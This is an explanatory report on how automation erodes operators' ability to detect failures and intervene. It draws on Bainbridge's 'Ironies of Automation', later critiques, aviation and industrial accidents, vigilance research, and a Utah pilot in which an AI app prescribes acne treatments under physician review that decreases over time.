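# How automation weakens operators' ability to notice failures and take over

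## What it means for automation to separate an operator from a system

Automation gives a machine work that a person used to do, but it seldom removes the person altogether. A pilot who once flew the aircraft now watches an autopilot fly it, and a plant controller watches valves that regulate themselves. Both are operators, the people responsible for the system working safely, and they must still step in when the machine goes wrong. Psychologists and engineers have argued for decades that this arrangement can weaken operators' ability to step in. The best-known statement of the argument is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation".

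A small medical programme in Utah is an unusually orderly example of the change from doing a task to watching it. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering an app that prescribes acne creams and gels to adults who have not seen a doctor. Utah set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber for the one-year pilot, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Physicians stay involved, but less over time. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that they would review the app's work in three phases.

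For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the next phase, which covers up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last phase, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involved an escalation or a side effect. The Pulse of NH's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026) quotes this description from the company. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports daily reviews followed by a weekly sample. The weekly and monthly intervals are more likely to be correct because HealthDay also reports them, though HealthDay and The Pulse of NH may both be relying on the company.

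A physician who reviews a prescription before it goes out can prevent any harm from a fault that shows in the record. Utah's pilot for acne medication excludes patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. If the app overlooks such an exclusion, a physician who notices can stop the medicine before it reaches the patient. An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions, gives some idea of what prior review catches. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the software proposed, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Those renewals may well have been harmless, but when physicians review only afterwards, a renewal goes out before anyone can ask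 for that information.

Once the app issues prescriptions itself, the patient may be using the cream before a physician opens the file. The physician can then stop the treatment early but can't prevent the initial exposure. For acne this is a small loss, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. With a drug that does its damage in a single dose, the same weekly review would come too late to help that patient and could only protect later ones. A later check is more useful the sooner it comes and the more slowly the harm develops.

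Checking only a sample of prescriptions further reduces the chance of noticing a rare fault. Suppose the app issues 500 prescriptions in a month, and five of them share a fault that no patient complains about. If a tenth of the prescriptions are sampled, the chance of missing all five is about 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the same fault affected 50 prescriptions, the chance of missing them all would be below 1%. A monthly sample is therefore a reasonable way to find common faults, but it gives an individual patient little protection from rare ones.

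The state does require evidence before it lets the company move on to the next phase. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary of the agreement by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists two conditions. The app must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases, and it must not miss any "hard stops", meaning patients it should have sent straight to a physician because they did not qualify for the drug. That still allows up to five disagreements in every hundred cases. The physicians' view prevails in those cases during the opening phase, but later the app's view prevails, at least until someone reviews the case.

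### Supervisory control and the four steps of an intervention

Engineers call the physician's position in the later phases supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan developed the idea in the 1960s for remote manipulators, including arms that a person on Earth might one day operate on the Moon. A signal takes more than two seconds to go there and back, so an operator who steers such an arm directly has to move it a little, stop, and wait to see the result. It is easier to give the arm a goal and let a computer on the Moon work out the movements, which leaves the operator in command of the overall task but no longer of each movement.

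This trade works only if the operator can take back some of that command. Such an intervention has four steps: noticing an abnormal event, understanding it, choosing a response, and carrying it out in time. A laboratory task called AutoCAMS makes these steps easy to tell apart. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students use it to supervise a simulated life-support system for a remote space capsule. The system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in range until one of nine malfunctions occurs, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor.

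A master alarm then comes on and a clock starts, and the student has to notice this. To diagnose the fault, they open readings that stay visible for ten seconds at a time. Two to four readings can identify most faults. They then choose a repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which they must control the affected subsystem by hand. If they sent the wrong order, the light stays red and they continue manual control until they find the right one.

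Failure at any step defeats the whole. A brilliant diagnostician who never sees the alarm is no use, and neither is one who sees it, finds the leak and sends the right order after the cabin has lost its air. The chance of a successful intervention is a product:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(understand) × P(choose well) × P(act in time)

where each factor assumes success at the steps before it. If every step goes right nine times in ten, the whole goes right about 66% of the time. If one factor is zero, improving the other three achieves nothing.

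Operators sometimes have to act before they fully understand a fault. Students in AutoCAMS cannot identify the most complex faults with certainty until they have intervened in the system. Where a safe general-purpose response exists, operators can also skip much of the diagnosis. A physician can tell a patient to stop using a cream before knowing why the skin has reacted, but a pilot at 10,000 metres has no comparable option.

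The four steps can also be split among different people. In the last phase of the Utah pilot, the patient takes over most of the noticing. The app's users have weekly check-ins and can reach a clinician around the clock, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and the company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. These channels work well for a burning rash but much less well for a fault the patient cannot feel, such as the app failing to apply a safety exclusion.

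### Stages, levels and degree of automation

Early work on dividing labour between people and machines treated it as a matter of giving each task to whichever did it better. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that set out what each does best, a comparison now known as the Fitts list. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement, while machines were better at tasks that needed speed, force, repetition or calculation.

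Some of the list's entries are out of date, especially pattern recognition. A more lasting problem is that the list compares people and machines task by task, as if the human tasks stayed the same whatever the machine took over. When an autopilot takes over the flying, the pilot has a new task, monitoring the autopilot, whether or not people are good at it.

In a 1978 report on undersea robots, Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the either-or choice with a scale of ten levels. In the version that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs them only if asked, and at level 10 it acts without involving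 them at all.

The ladder mainly concerns decisions and actions, but a machine can also take over the work that comes before them. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens included that work by proposing four stages, each with its own range of levels. The stages follow a simple model of how people process information, and the acne app goes through all four.

| Stage | What the acne app does | A lower level at the same stage |
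|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Takes a five-angle face scan and a medical history | A physician examines the skin and asks the questions, and software stores the answers |
| Analysing information | Scores the acne from clear to severe | Software highlights inflamed areas and a physician grades them |
| Choosing an action | Picks a treatment from eight topical medicines | Software lists several suitable medicines and a physician picks one |
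| Carrying out the action | Sends the prescription to a pharmacy | Software fills in the form and a physician sends it |

The levels at different stages can vary independently. A clinic could let software grade the acne and leave the choice of cream to a dermatologist, or do the reverse. In the Utah pilot, only the fourth row changes. The app starts at about level 5, where it acts if the physicians approve, and moves to about level 7, where it acts and the physician finds out afterwards. The last phase doesn't match any level exactly, because the physician learns of most prescriptions only if they are included in the sample or something goes wrong.

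In 2010, Wickens and colleagues combined stages and levels into a single ranking, the degree of automation. As Manzey and colleagues explain it, a system has a higher degree if it works at a higher level within a stage or extends to later stages. An alarm that names the specific danger ranks above a bare master alarm but below a system that also recommends a response.

The same experiment gives a clearer example. One group of students had an aid that diagnosed the fault and left the rest to them. A second group's aid also listed the necessary actions, and a third group's aid carried them out as well once the student had confirmed the plan. Each aid can be described by four digits, one each for gathering, analysing, choosing and carrying out, with 1 where the aid contributes to that stage and 0 where it does not. The diagnostic aid is then (0, 1, 0, 0), the aid with recommendations (0, 1,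 1, 0) and the aid that also acts (0, 1, 1, 1). Each aid after the first contributes to the same stages as the one before it and to one more, so their order from least to most automated is clear.

Other pairs of systems can be ranked only by convention. Researchers usually count automation of a later stage as more automation than the same level at an earlier stage, so software that only selects a treatment ranks above software that only makes a diagnosis. Some pairs can't be ranked even by convention. A program that diagnoses with no human involvement but offers no advice has a higher level of automation than one that makes no diagnosis and only narrows the list of possible treatments, but the second program automates a later stage, and there is no common unit for combining level and stage. Degree of automation is therefore a partial ranking, and a claim that "more automation" has some effect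 on people is meaningful only for systems that the ranking can compare.

### Four kinds of distance

The degree of automation describes how much of the work the machine does, but not how far or in what respect the operator has moved from the system. The four kinds of distance below are this report's own division, not an established taxonomy.

An operator can be distant from the action because the machine now makes the movement or sends the prescription. The operator can also be distant from information about the system's state. For example, a student in AutoCAMS sees a reading only after opening it, and a physician reviewing a photograph cannot touch the skin. Distance in time is the gap between the machine's act and the earliest moment the operator could respond. Distance in place is physical distance, in metres or kilometres.

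Physical distance may do little to separate an operator from a system. In September 2001, Jacques Marescaux, working in New York, used a remotely controlled robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. The instruments followed his hands with a delay of about 155 milliseconds, and a camera showed the operating field throughout. Marescaux remained in control because he decided every cut the robot made, although surgeons at a console usually lose some of the feel of the tissue.

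The passenger beside a driver is the opposite case. They sit within arm's reach of the wheel and see nearly everything the driver sees, at the same moment, but they cannot brake. A driving instructor in the same seat has the same view and a second brake pedal, and that pedal alone removes most of the instructor's distance from the action.

Place belongs on the list because some actions require someone to be physically present. In these cases it seems to matter only through the delay and loss of information it brings, but if the line between New York and Strasbourg had failed during the operation, only people in the operating room could have helped the patient. An operator may not discover that an action requires someone on site until the remote controls stop working.

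Compared with the first phase of the Utah pilot, the second mainly adds a delay before physicians see a case, and it removes their power to hold a prescription back. The last phase adds more delay and leaves physicians with much less information, because they never see most of the cases. Their physical distance from the system may stay the same through all three phases.

Distance describes how the work is arranged, not the person's state of mind. The instructor with the brake pedal, for example, may be daydreaming. Someone close to the system in all four respects can still fail to notice a problem, and part of the case against automation is that distance makes this more likely.

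### Ability, authority and willingness

An operator who can carry out all four steps has the ability to intervene. Authority is the right, under a law, a contract or a chain of command, to stop or overrule the system. A person can have authority without ability, as in Utah's prescription service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible for the proper and efficient monitoring" of the service. According to Holland & Knight, each prescription record also carries the identification number of an overseeing prescriber. In the last phase, most prescriptions will bear the number of a clinician who may never have looked at them. That clinician has authority over the prescription but cannot correct it until something brings it to their attention. Legal duties of human oversight can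 leave people in the same position.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board had the opposite problem with the Doctronic renewals. It had identified what it saw as a danger and chosen a response, but it lacked the authority to carry that response out. The board learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. In April 2026 it asked for the programme to be suspended, arguing that renewing a prescription requires clinical reassessment. The state offices declined, though HealthDay reports that Utah did drop two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews.

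The last condition is that the operator is willing to intervene. A reviewer may see an error and have the authority to correct it, but let it pass because it looks small or because overruling the app means extra work. Incentives can add to this reluctance. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, one member of the physician team overseeing the pilot is also the company's chief medical advisor. Every disagreement a reviewer records also counts against the 95% target the company must reach before it can reduce the reviewing. None of the published accounts suggests that reviewers have held back, and the board's physician is presumably there in part to guard against it. If reviewers did hold back, better displays and more training would not help much, because these improve reviewers' ability to intervene rather than their willingness.

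## Bainbridge's argument of 1983, premise by premise

Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to take away operators' ability to intervene while continuing to depend on it. Bainbridge, who worked at University College London, first presented the argument in 1982 at an engineering conference in Baden-Baden. The journal *Automatica* published a five-page version the next year. The paper deals mainly with process industries such as oil refining and power generation, where operators regulate temperatures, flows and pressures from a control room, with some examples from aircraft.

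In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one might expect. Engineers expected automation to remove the problems that human operators cause, but she thought it could enlarge those problems. She reports no experiment of her own and reasons from other people's studies, her knowledge of working plants, and general facts about memory and skill, so some of her premises have much better support than others.

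### Wiener and Curry's forerunner

Three years earlier, in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA had raised many of the same worries about airliners. They accepted that automatic devices control aircraft very well but doubted that they could eliminate human error. One of their cases was a twin-engined Nord 262 that took off from Los Angeles in March 1979. It had a device that detects a loss of engine power and feathers the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air, so that a hurried crew will not shut down the wrong engine. A broken hose set the device off on an engine that had lost no power. The crew then shut down the other engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

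Wiener and Curry also collected reports from people who trained airline pilots. Copilots who had flown highly automated wide-body jets showed a noticeable loss of skill when they moved to simpler aircraft to become captains. One training manager complained of their "inactivity or complacency" and had doubled their training time on regular routes. Wiener and Curry admitted that no accident investigation had yet named lost flying skill as a factor. They left for later research whether a person monitoring a system detects failures better or worse than one controlling it, whether people need time to warm up when they take over, and how quickly unused skills fade. Bainbridge took a position on most of these questions, largely without new data, and added an argument that connected the answers.

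### The five premises

Bainbridge did not number her premises, but the argument has five.

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the rest, including abnormal conditions.
2. To take over, an operator needs manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves and a current picture of its state.
3. People build and keep all of these by controlling the process.
4. Automation takes that practice away.
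5. Nobody can watch for rare events for long, or check in real time the decisions that a computer makes faster, and on more factors, than a person can handle.

Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator a task "which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is already running the process.

Under premise 1, operators must take over when something goes wrong. Premises 2 to 4 are the reasons people who have only been supervising will lack what that job requires. Premise 5 rules out an easier arrangement, in which the operator only watches and calls a more experienced colleague when something looks wrong. Bainbridge adds that the colleague will be no better prepared without recent practice.

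### What designers leave to people

A designer who regards operators as unreliable will try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge points out that designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble in the finished plant. She had no figures for this, and explains that people who had collected some were reluctant to publish them because they were hard to interpret.

Her claim that operators are left with the tasks designers cannot automate needs less evidence, because engineers cannot program what they cannot specify. In the plants she describes, normal running and shutdown might be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stayed manual. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them.

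Bainbridge anticipated the objection that engineers should automate the handling of abnormal conditions as well, and she accepted part of it. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the plant shut itself down, and for failures that develop within seconds she thought only an automatic response would do. A lift, for example, stops when it detects a fault, and its passengers need no skill. Her conclusion therefore does not apply to systems with a safe stop, because nobody has to take over.

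An aircraft cannot stop safely in mid-air when something fails. Engineers can automate the response to every failure they foresee, but someone must still handle the rest. The failures left after each improvement are fewer and stranger, because nobody thought of them.

Bainbridge also gives two reasons for keeping human operators even where machines could do the work. Automating some modes of operation may cost more than the product justifies, and the public may refuse to accept a dangerous system with no human in it. Both were reasonable assumptions for her time, but costs and public attitudes change, so this part of the premise needs checking for each system.

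### Skill, knowledge and a current picture

Bainbridge illustrates manual skill with the step change, in which an operator moves the output of a process from one level to another. According to several studies she cites from a 1974 collection, experienced operators make very few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. When an inexperienced operator makes the change, the output swings above and below the target.

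Experienced operators know better than inexperienced ones how far to move a control and when. Suppose a valve takes five minutes to show its full effect. An experienced operator opens it by the right amount and waits. A less practised one sees no change after a minute, opens it further, overshoots, and then closes it too far. Bainbridge writes that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially this sense of amount and timing, so a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring an automated process "may now be an ...".

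Such an operator may set the process oscillating when taking over. It then becomes hard to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the operator's own corrections, and each further correction adds work. This happens when the process is already going wrong and needs unusual handling. The operator should therefore be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be less skilled and busier.

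The studies behind this example compare novices with experts. They do not compare practised experts with experts who have stopped practising, and Bainbridge cites nothing for the claim that skills fade. She infers that a rusty expert performs like a novice, which is plausible, but the essay does not show how much skill people lose or how quickly.

Operators need knowledge most when a fault is unfamiliar and they have to work out a new strategy. Bainbridge gives two reasons why a supervisor would have too little of it. First, people recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it. As an example, she asks readers to think of a school subject they passed an exam in and never thought about again. Second, people acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises.

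The first supervisors of an automated plant may escape this problem, because many of them used to run it by hand. Bainbridge reports "some concern" that they are relying on those skills, which later generations cannot be expected to have. Suppose a plant automates when its operators are 40 and they retire at 60. For twenty years, its record of successful takeovers reflects experience that the plant no longer provides, and managers who judge the automation by that record will think it safer than it is. Bainbridge cites no evidence here and presents the point as a conjecture. If she is right, early success with automation is weak evidence of how the next generation of operators will cope.

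The operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge writes that in manually controlled plants, operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Citing her own earlier research, she says that operators with this feel remember the results of their predictions and decisions rather than a list of raw readings. They might remember, for instance, that a tank will be full in twenty minutes and that the inflow must come down before then. Someone who has to take over suddenly has had no time to work these things out and must act on minimal information.

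Bainbridge would prefer operators to keep in practice by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift, but "if this suggestion is laughable", she says, they must have simulator practice. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, though fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so trainers can at most teach general problem-solving strategies. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

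This leads to what she calls perhaps "the final irony", that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators get about fifty chances a year to practise at a plant that needs human help every week, but almost none at a plant that needs it once in ten years, so the second plant's owner must pay for practice that the first plant's operators get free. Training people for something they do once a decade is worth the expense only when a failed intervention would be very costly. Bainbridge gives no figures and says only that such systems "may" need the investment.

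Operators sometimes keep in practice by turning the automation off. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant whose operators ran it by hand at night unless managers were there. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, because without it their job is both boring and very responsible. One plant is weak evidence, and its operators may have distrusted the equipment. Still, Wiener and Curry had noticed that many airline crews regularly turned off the autopilot to keep up their flying skills. Automation removes practice only where employers require operators to use it or operators stop bothering to turn it off.

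The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) raised a different objection, which bears on premise 3. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, he argued that people lose touch with a system because it gives them too little feedback, and that handing over the work does not by itself have this effect. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power from an outer engine. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman suggested that if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead, the first officer would probably have remarked on having to correct more and more, and the captain would have learned of the trouble without touching the controls.

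Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by countering each change until the trend is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual movements. But if Norman is right, people can keep track of a process that someone else controls, and premise 3 is too strong on that point. The premise remains much more plausible for manual skill, because hearing about the flying doesn't replace practice. Norman conceded that reliance on automation may have degraded manual skills.

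His thought experiment also assumes that a human colleague would comment on what was happening. In a 1979 crash on Cape Cod, a first officer failed to realise that the captain, who was flying, had become incapacitated. Norman uses the case to show that people can lose track of what is happening even without automation, but it also shows that a human at the controls may say nothing. In a United Airlines simulator study that he quotes, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

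### Watching and checking

Bainbridge bases her claim about monitoring on vigilance research, citing N. H. Mackworth's 1950 work. She concludes that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention to a display on which very little happens. From this she infers that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". That inference is too strong, because people who miss more signals as time passes do not necessarily miss all of them.

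It was also uncertain whether the laboratory findings applied to control rooms. Wiener and Curry noted that vigilance experiments mostly ask people to detect something simple, such as a light, while monitoring an aircraft often requires reasoning. For example, a pilot with 100 miles to go, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour, needs 50 gallons and has to realise that 40 are not enough. Wiener and Curry left open whether this kind of monitoring also gets worse with time, but Bainbridge treated the question as settled.

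One traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them keep a log. Bainbridge dismisses this method because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She cites nothing for this claim, but anyone who has copied out a long column of figures will probably find it plausible.

A stronger reply to premise 5 is to use alarms for monitoring. Bainbridge agrees that this is necessary, and even recommends "alarms on alarms" where someone has to notice an unlikely event quickly. But she worries about who will notice when the alarm itself fails, because people will not closely watch equipment that has worked well for a long time.

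Logically, this regress never ends, but in practice each layer can make an unnoticed failure much rarer. Suppose a control system fails once a year and its alarm fails to sound one time in a hundred. If the two fail independently, a failure without an alarm happens about once a century. That estimate no longer holds if the control system and the alarm share a sensor or a power supply, because one fault can then disable both.

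The record of cockpit alarms is mixed. After the United States required ground proximity warnings in 1974, crashes into terrain fell dramatically, and Wiener and Curry credited the device with much of the drop. Yet in 1978 the same kind of warning went off three times during an approach to Rochester, New York, and the captain landed anyway, 61 knots too fast, and ran off the end of the runway. Two years earlier, a false stall warning had led a crew in Denver to abandon a take-off too late to stop on the runway. An alarm can detect a problem, but the operator still has to decide whether to believe it and what to do. More alarms can make this harder, and the Boeing 747 already had 455 warnings and caution alerts.

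Bainbridge's argument about checking relies much less on experiments. When engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies its criteria more exactly. An operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no reliable standard for what is acceptable and so, Bainbridge writes, "has been given an impossible task".

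This conclusion is also too strong, because judging a result can be much easier than producing it. A pilot who cannot calculate the most economical descent can still see that the aircraft is heading for a mountain. Operators can catch such gross errors if they look in time and have some independent sign of what is right. Bainbridge's argument holds for errors that only an equally good calculation would reveal, such as a descent that wastes 3% of the fuel or a drug dose slightly too high for a patient's kidneys.

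### How much the premises prove

The premises show that a supervisor will be worse prepared to take over than someone already in control, but not that only the person in control can succeed. How far they support that stronger claim depends on time, because some of the things an operator needs go out of date faster than others.

Manual skill and knowledge survive for a while without use, and an operator can refresh them in a simulator or by running the plant by hand for part of a shift. Knowledge of the plant's current state goes out of date as the process changes, so an operator cannot get it from last week's practice. The operator must either have been following the process shortly before the alarm or have time to catch up after it. If the plant will stay stable for half an hour, a well-trained supervisor may be able to do what Bainbridge says only a controller can, but training alone is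 not enough when there is less time. She comes close to saying this in her conclusion, where she calls people impressive problem solvers when they have no time pressure and less effective under it.

Some later writers state her argument more strongly than she did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which applies it to people supervising AI agents, summarises the irony as a loss of skill and awareness that grows as the automated system becomes more capable. Bainbridge's best-known claim of this form is about the operator's contribution, which she said may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. Her remark about training for the most successful systems implies that operators get less practice as systems become more reliable, but she did not measure how performance changes with the amount of automation.

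### Strauch on what remained unresolved

In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2018), Barry Strauch compared Bainbridge's claims with accidents on aircraft, ships and pipelines, several of which he had helped to investigate at the US National Transportation Safety Board. He accepted her argument almost entirely and added problems she had not described.

Three of his cases involve an autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed. In 1984 a DC-10 touched down in New York 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway. In 2009 a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam slowed to 107 knots although its crew had selected 144, and nine people died in the crash. In both cases the autothrottle had malfunctioned and the pilots had not monitored their speed. In 2013 a Boeing 777 struck the edge of the runway at San Francisco about 20 knots below its selected speed,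 and three people died. The autothrottle had stopped controlling speed after a pilot reduced thrust by hand. Nothing had malfunctioned, but neither the pilots nor their airline knew that the autothrottle could do this.

These accidents fit premise 5 well. They also show how slowly an industry can learn, because the same lapse recurred over almost thirty years even though airlines and regulators read each other's accident reports. The airline in the San Francisco crash discouraged its pilots from flying by hand.

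Strauch quotes Bainbridge's description of an operator who sets a process oscillating, and an accident on the cruise ship *Crown Princess* fits it almost literally. The captain and staff captain had entered unsuitable settings into the automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. They handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. Within minutes the turns grew sharper, so he switched to manual steering and made them worse, until the ship leaned 24 degrees and 298 people were hurt. Nothing in Strauch's account suggests that the second mate had lost any skill, but he did not know the settings. The case therefore supports Bainbridge's point about a current picture better than her point about fading skill.

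The China Airlines dive is similarly open to interpretation. Strauch cites it as an example of how poorly people monitor over long periods, and investigators did fault the captain for not watching the instruments. Norman blames the autopilot for compensating without alerting the crew. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the accident alone which factor mattered more.

In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. Controllers in Edmonton, Alberta, misread the alarms for more than 17 hours. They thought a gap had formed in the flow of oil, so they twice restarted the pumps, which pushed more oil out through the break. They asked supervisors for help, but the supervisors accepted the wrong diagnosis, much as Bainbridge had warned. The controllers had trained on simulators, but the sessions had become routine and didn't prepare them for this event.

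Strauch adds that automation can hide a weakness the operator already had. The captain of a commuter aircraft that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two qualifying flight examinations before passing each on the second attempt, and had trouble with instrument approaches in both. In service, he usually let the autopilot fly these approaches. On the last flight, the autopilot held the flight path accurately, but the pilot had to control the speed on that aircraft, and he let it fall until the aircraft stalled. Strauch also argues that designers keep adding functions faster than companies train people to use them, because training costs money and brings in no revenue.

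He doubts that the ironies will soon be resolved. As long as nobody can guarantee a fault-free system, regulators and the public will want a person standing by, and that person will face the difficulties Bainbridge described. We cannot tell from accidents how common those difficulties are, because successful takeovers are rarely investigated. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) acknowledge the same limit in their review of published cases, *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?*

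Strauch also concedes that accidents have become rarer. The United States had two or three major airline accidents a year when Bainbridge's essay came out, but he could find none involving a fatality on a commercial jet there since 2013. He attributes this partly to better equipment, including automatic warnings of terrain and other aircraft. The decline is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, which concerns what happens once a person has to step in. Suppose operators have to step in 100 times a year and fail in 10% of cases, causing ten accidents. If automation reduces those occasions to ten but raises the failure rate to 30%, there are three accidents. The system is much safer even though operators are three times as likely to fail when they step in.

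### Hollnagel and Dekker on people as components

The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, accept Bainbridge's ironies and extend them to the whole field of human factors, which studies how to fit work and machines to people. They argue that the field treats people as unreliable machine parts and tries to remove the variation in how they work, through training, procedures and design as well as automation. In their view, systems work only because people vary what they do. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure a new monitor before each heart operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, and who came to call the reconfigured display the "normal" screen.

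They directly criticize Bainbridge only for not explicitly addressing the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else unchanged. She did not use the term, but she largely covered the idea. She wrote that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder, and she agreed with earlier critics that the Fitts list ignores how people and computers work together.

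Hollnagel and Dekker differ more from Bainbridge on remedies. Bainbridge wanted operators to practice more, by hand or in simulators. Hollnagel and Dekker are wary of training that narrows people to fixed responses, and they cite research suggesting that breaking a procedure can be safer than following it when conditions are unusual. But Bainbridge also wanted trainers to teach general strategies for unfamiliar faults, so the two positions are closer than they seem. Hollnagel and Dekker offer examples but no new measurements, and they do not show how often departing from a procedure helps or harms.

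Their main recent example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes after software that the pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training. The crashes support Bainbridge's claims that designers' errors reach the operator and that taking over requires knowledge of the system. They fit her third premise less well, because the pilots would not have learned that the software existed from hours of flying by hand.

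## Why operators stop noticing that something is wrong

Noticing a fault is the first of the four steps of an intervention. Bainbridge relied largely on laboratory studies of people watching for rare signals to argue that supervisors will fail at this step, but supervisors can also miss a fault for other reasons. People often use three terms for these lapses interchangeably, although they lead to different predictions.

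The vigilance decrement is the decline in how well people detect rare signals the longer they watch for them, and it should occur whether or not a machine is helping them. Automation complacency means checking an automatic system less than its reliability warrants. If complacency is why operators miss problems, how often they miss them should depend on the system's past reliability and on what else the operators have to do. Automation bias means following an automatic system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Because of this bias, people with an automatic aid should sometimes do worse than people without one.

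### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more and more of the blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council review.

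Mackworth had people watch a blank clock face on which a pointer moved one small step every second. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, then slightly more over the rest of the two-hour session. A telephone call midway through the session brought performance back up, so tired eyes were probably not the main cause.

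The clock gave no advice and had no record of reliability, so neither complacency nor automation bias can explain the result. Mackworth's watchers still caught almost three-quarters of the jumps in the second hour.

People may miss more signals because they can no longer tell them from the background so well, or because they now want more evidence before they respond. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by using two rates: the hit rate H, which is the share of signals a person reports, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of non-signals the person reports by mistake. Sensitivity is then

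d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a watcher begins with 84% hits and 5% false alarms, and an hour later has 74% hits and 2.3% false alarms. In both cases d′ is about 2.6. The watcher can still tell a double jump from a single one but has become more reluctant to report it.

According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, many experiments have found this pattern. One likely reason is that watchers learn how rare the signals are and adjust to it. A true loss of sensitivity seems to occur mainly in very demanding tasks, for example when signals are faint, events come quickly or the watcher has to hold something in memory. Much of the decrement may therefore be a reasonable adjustment, but it is dangerous when the watcher is looking for submarines.

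Wiener and Curry had asked whether such findings apply to complex monitoring, and the experiments in the chapter conflict. When people watched three displays at once, their detection began to fall from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. A control room operator may therefore miss signals from the start of a shift without getting worse, in which case changing the operator every half-hour would do little to help.

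### Complacency and steady reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that a machine's track record can make people miss its failures. Participants used a simple flight simulation on a PC, keeping a target centred with a joystick and moving fuel between tanks while a program monitored four gauges. When a pointer drifted, the program usually turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key.

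*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes this design with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge faults. The program caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for some participants and 9 (56.25%) for others. For another group, it alternated between these two rates from block to block. On average, the steady and alternating programs left people the same number of faults to catch themselves, so the only difference was whether the rate changed between blocks.

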